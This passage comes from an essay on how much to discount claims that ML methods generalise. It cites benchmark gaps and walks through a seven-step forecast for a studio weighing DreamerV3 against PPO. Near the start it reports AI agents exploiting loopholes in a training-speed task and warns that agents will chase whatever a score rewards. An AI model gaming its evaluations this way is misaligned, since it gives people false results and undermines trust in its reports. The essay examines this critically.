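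This experiment is a harsh test of the case for automation because inventing a training method is much harder than tuning an existing one. Agents do better on narrow tasks with a clear score. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* asked models to train a small image classifier to a fixed accuracy as quickly as possible. Fable set a new record, but the models also exploited loopholes in the task. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes a similar distinction between problems where success is easy to verify and open-ended ones.

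Automation can therefore shrink or increase the discount. It should shrink for a company that lets an agent tune a method for its own product and then checks the result on data the agent never saw, because that company can expect something near the tuned score. It should increase for a reader of research that agents carried out, who should assume a higher rate of false reports unless someone re-ran the final version with new seeds. Both effects should persist as agents improve beyond their October 2026 level, because better agents will find better settings and also search harder for whatever the score rewards.

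### Is there a ready-made discount?

No one seems to have published a calibrated standard correction for generality claims, such as "take off 30%". Calibrating one would mean collecting many generality claims, recording what each study disclosed, testing every method in domains its developers hadn't chosen, and working out how often studies of each type held up.

The few measured gaps differ too much to average. METR's maintainers rejected about half of the passing code. Omi and colleagues found that borrowed settings lost about a quarter of the tuned score. The largest gap comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), a critique of forecasts based on METR's chart. Naam estimated time horizons for current models by extrapolating from Epoch's index, then compared them with figures from OpenAI and Google about work inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated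 horizons were 33 and 41 times as long.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, which would affect the trend as well as the level. I would not apply a factor of 33 to other forecasts.

Naam's comparison sets an extrapolation against two companies' own definitions of a task, and messy office work differs from METR's self-contained problems in many ways. METR (2026) cautions that its 80% horizons are not fully independent of its 50% horizons, because the fitted curve has only two parameters. Naam's figures are weaker evidence for the exact ratio than for the broader claim that benchmark horizons don't transfer directly to office work.

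These gaps also overlap. Tuning a model to pass automated tests may be part of why maintainers reject its code, so taking off a half for one problem and a quarter for the other would count some of the same inflation twice. A forecaster should use only the measured gap closest to the question.

### The procedure, applied to DreamerV3

Suppose a games studio has a new two-dimensional survival game and has already tuned a PPO agent to play it. The studio reads the first DreamerV3 preprint and wonders whether to switch to DreamerV3. The probabilities below are judgments, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

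1. **Turn the claim into a prediction that could fail.** "DreamerV3 masters diverse domains" can't be scored. "With its published settings, DreamerV3 will beat our PPO agent on levels neither has seen" can.

2. **Set a prior without the report.** New algorithms with fixed settings don't often beat a tuned rival on its home ground, so the studio might start at 20%.

3. **Estimate the false-report rate from visible facts.** The researchers say they froze the settings before trying Crafter, BSuite and Minecraft, which is a strong point in their favour. Against that, they picked the domains themselves and didn't say how many settings they had tried. A rate between 10% and 20% seems reasonable, and gives a probability between 53% and 69%.

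4. **Compare the new domain with the tested ones.** The studio's game resembles Crafter, so the estimate can stand. If the game hid its only reward at the end of a long path, DreamerV3's zero on Deep Sea would be a reason to go well below 50%. For a warehouse robot with no simulator, the preprint would say very little, and a false-report rate of 60% would leave the studio at 27%.

5. **Add back what the user can do.** The studio can probably afford a few dozen training runs. That makes success with DreamerV3 more likely than the figure for its published settings, as long as the studio keeps some levels out of the tuning. A single pilot run would also tell it more than any further reading.

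6. **Treat a trend as a separate claim.** Someone might want to extrapolate the rise in median Atari scores from DreamerV2 through the two versions of DreamerV3. The designers had seen more Atari results before each new version, so inflation may have grown along the way. Domains that were new to each version would give a safer slope.

7. **Write the forecast down and score it.** If the studio records 60% and the reasons for it, the result will show a little about whether its false-report rates are too generous. A few hundred such records from different users would be enough to start calibrating a discount.
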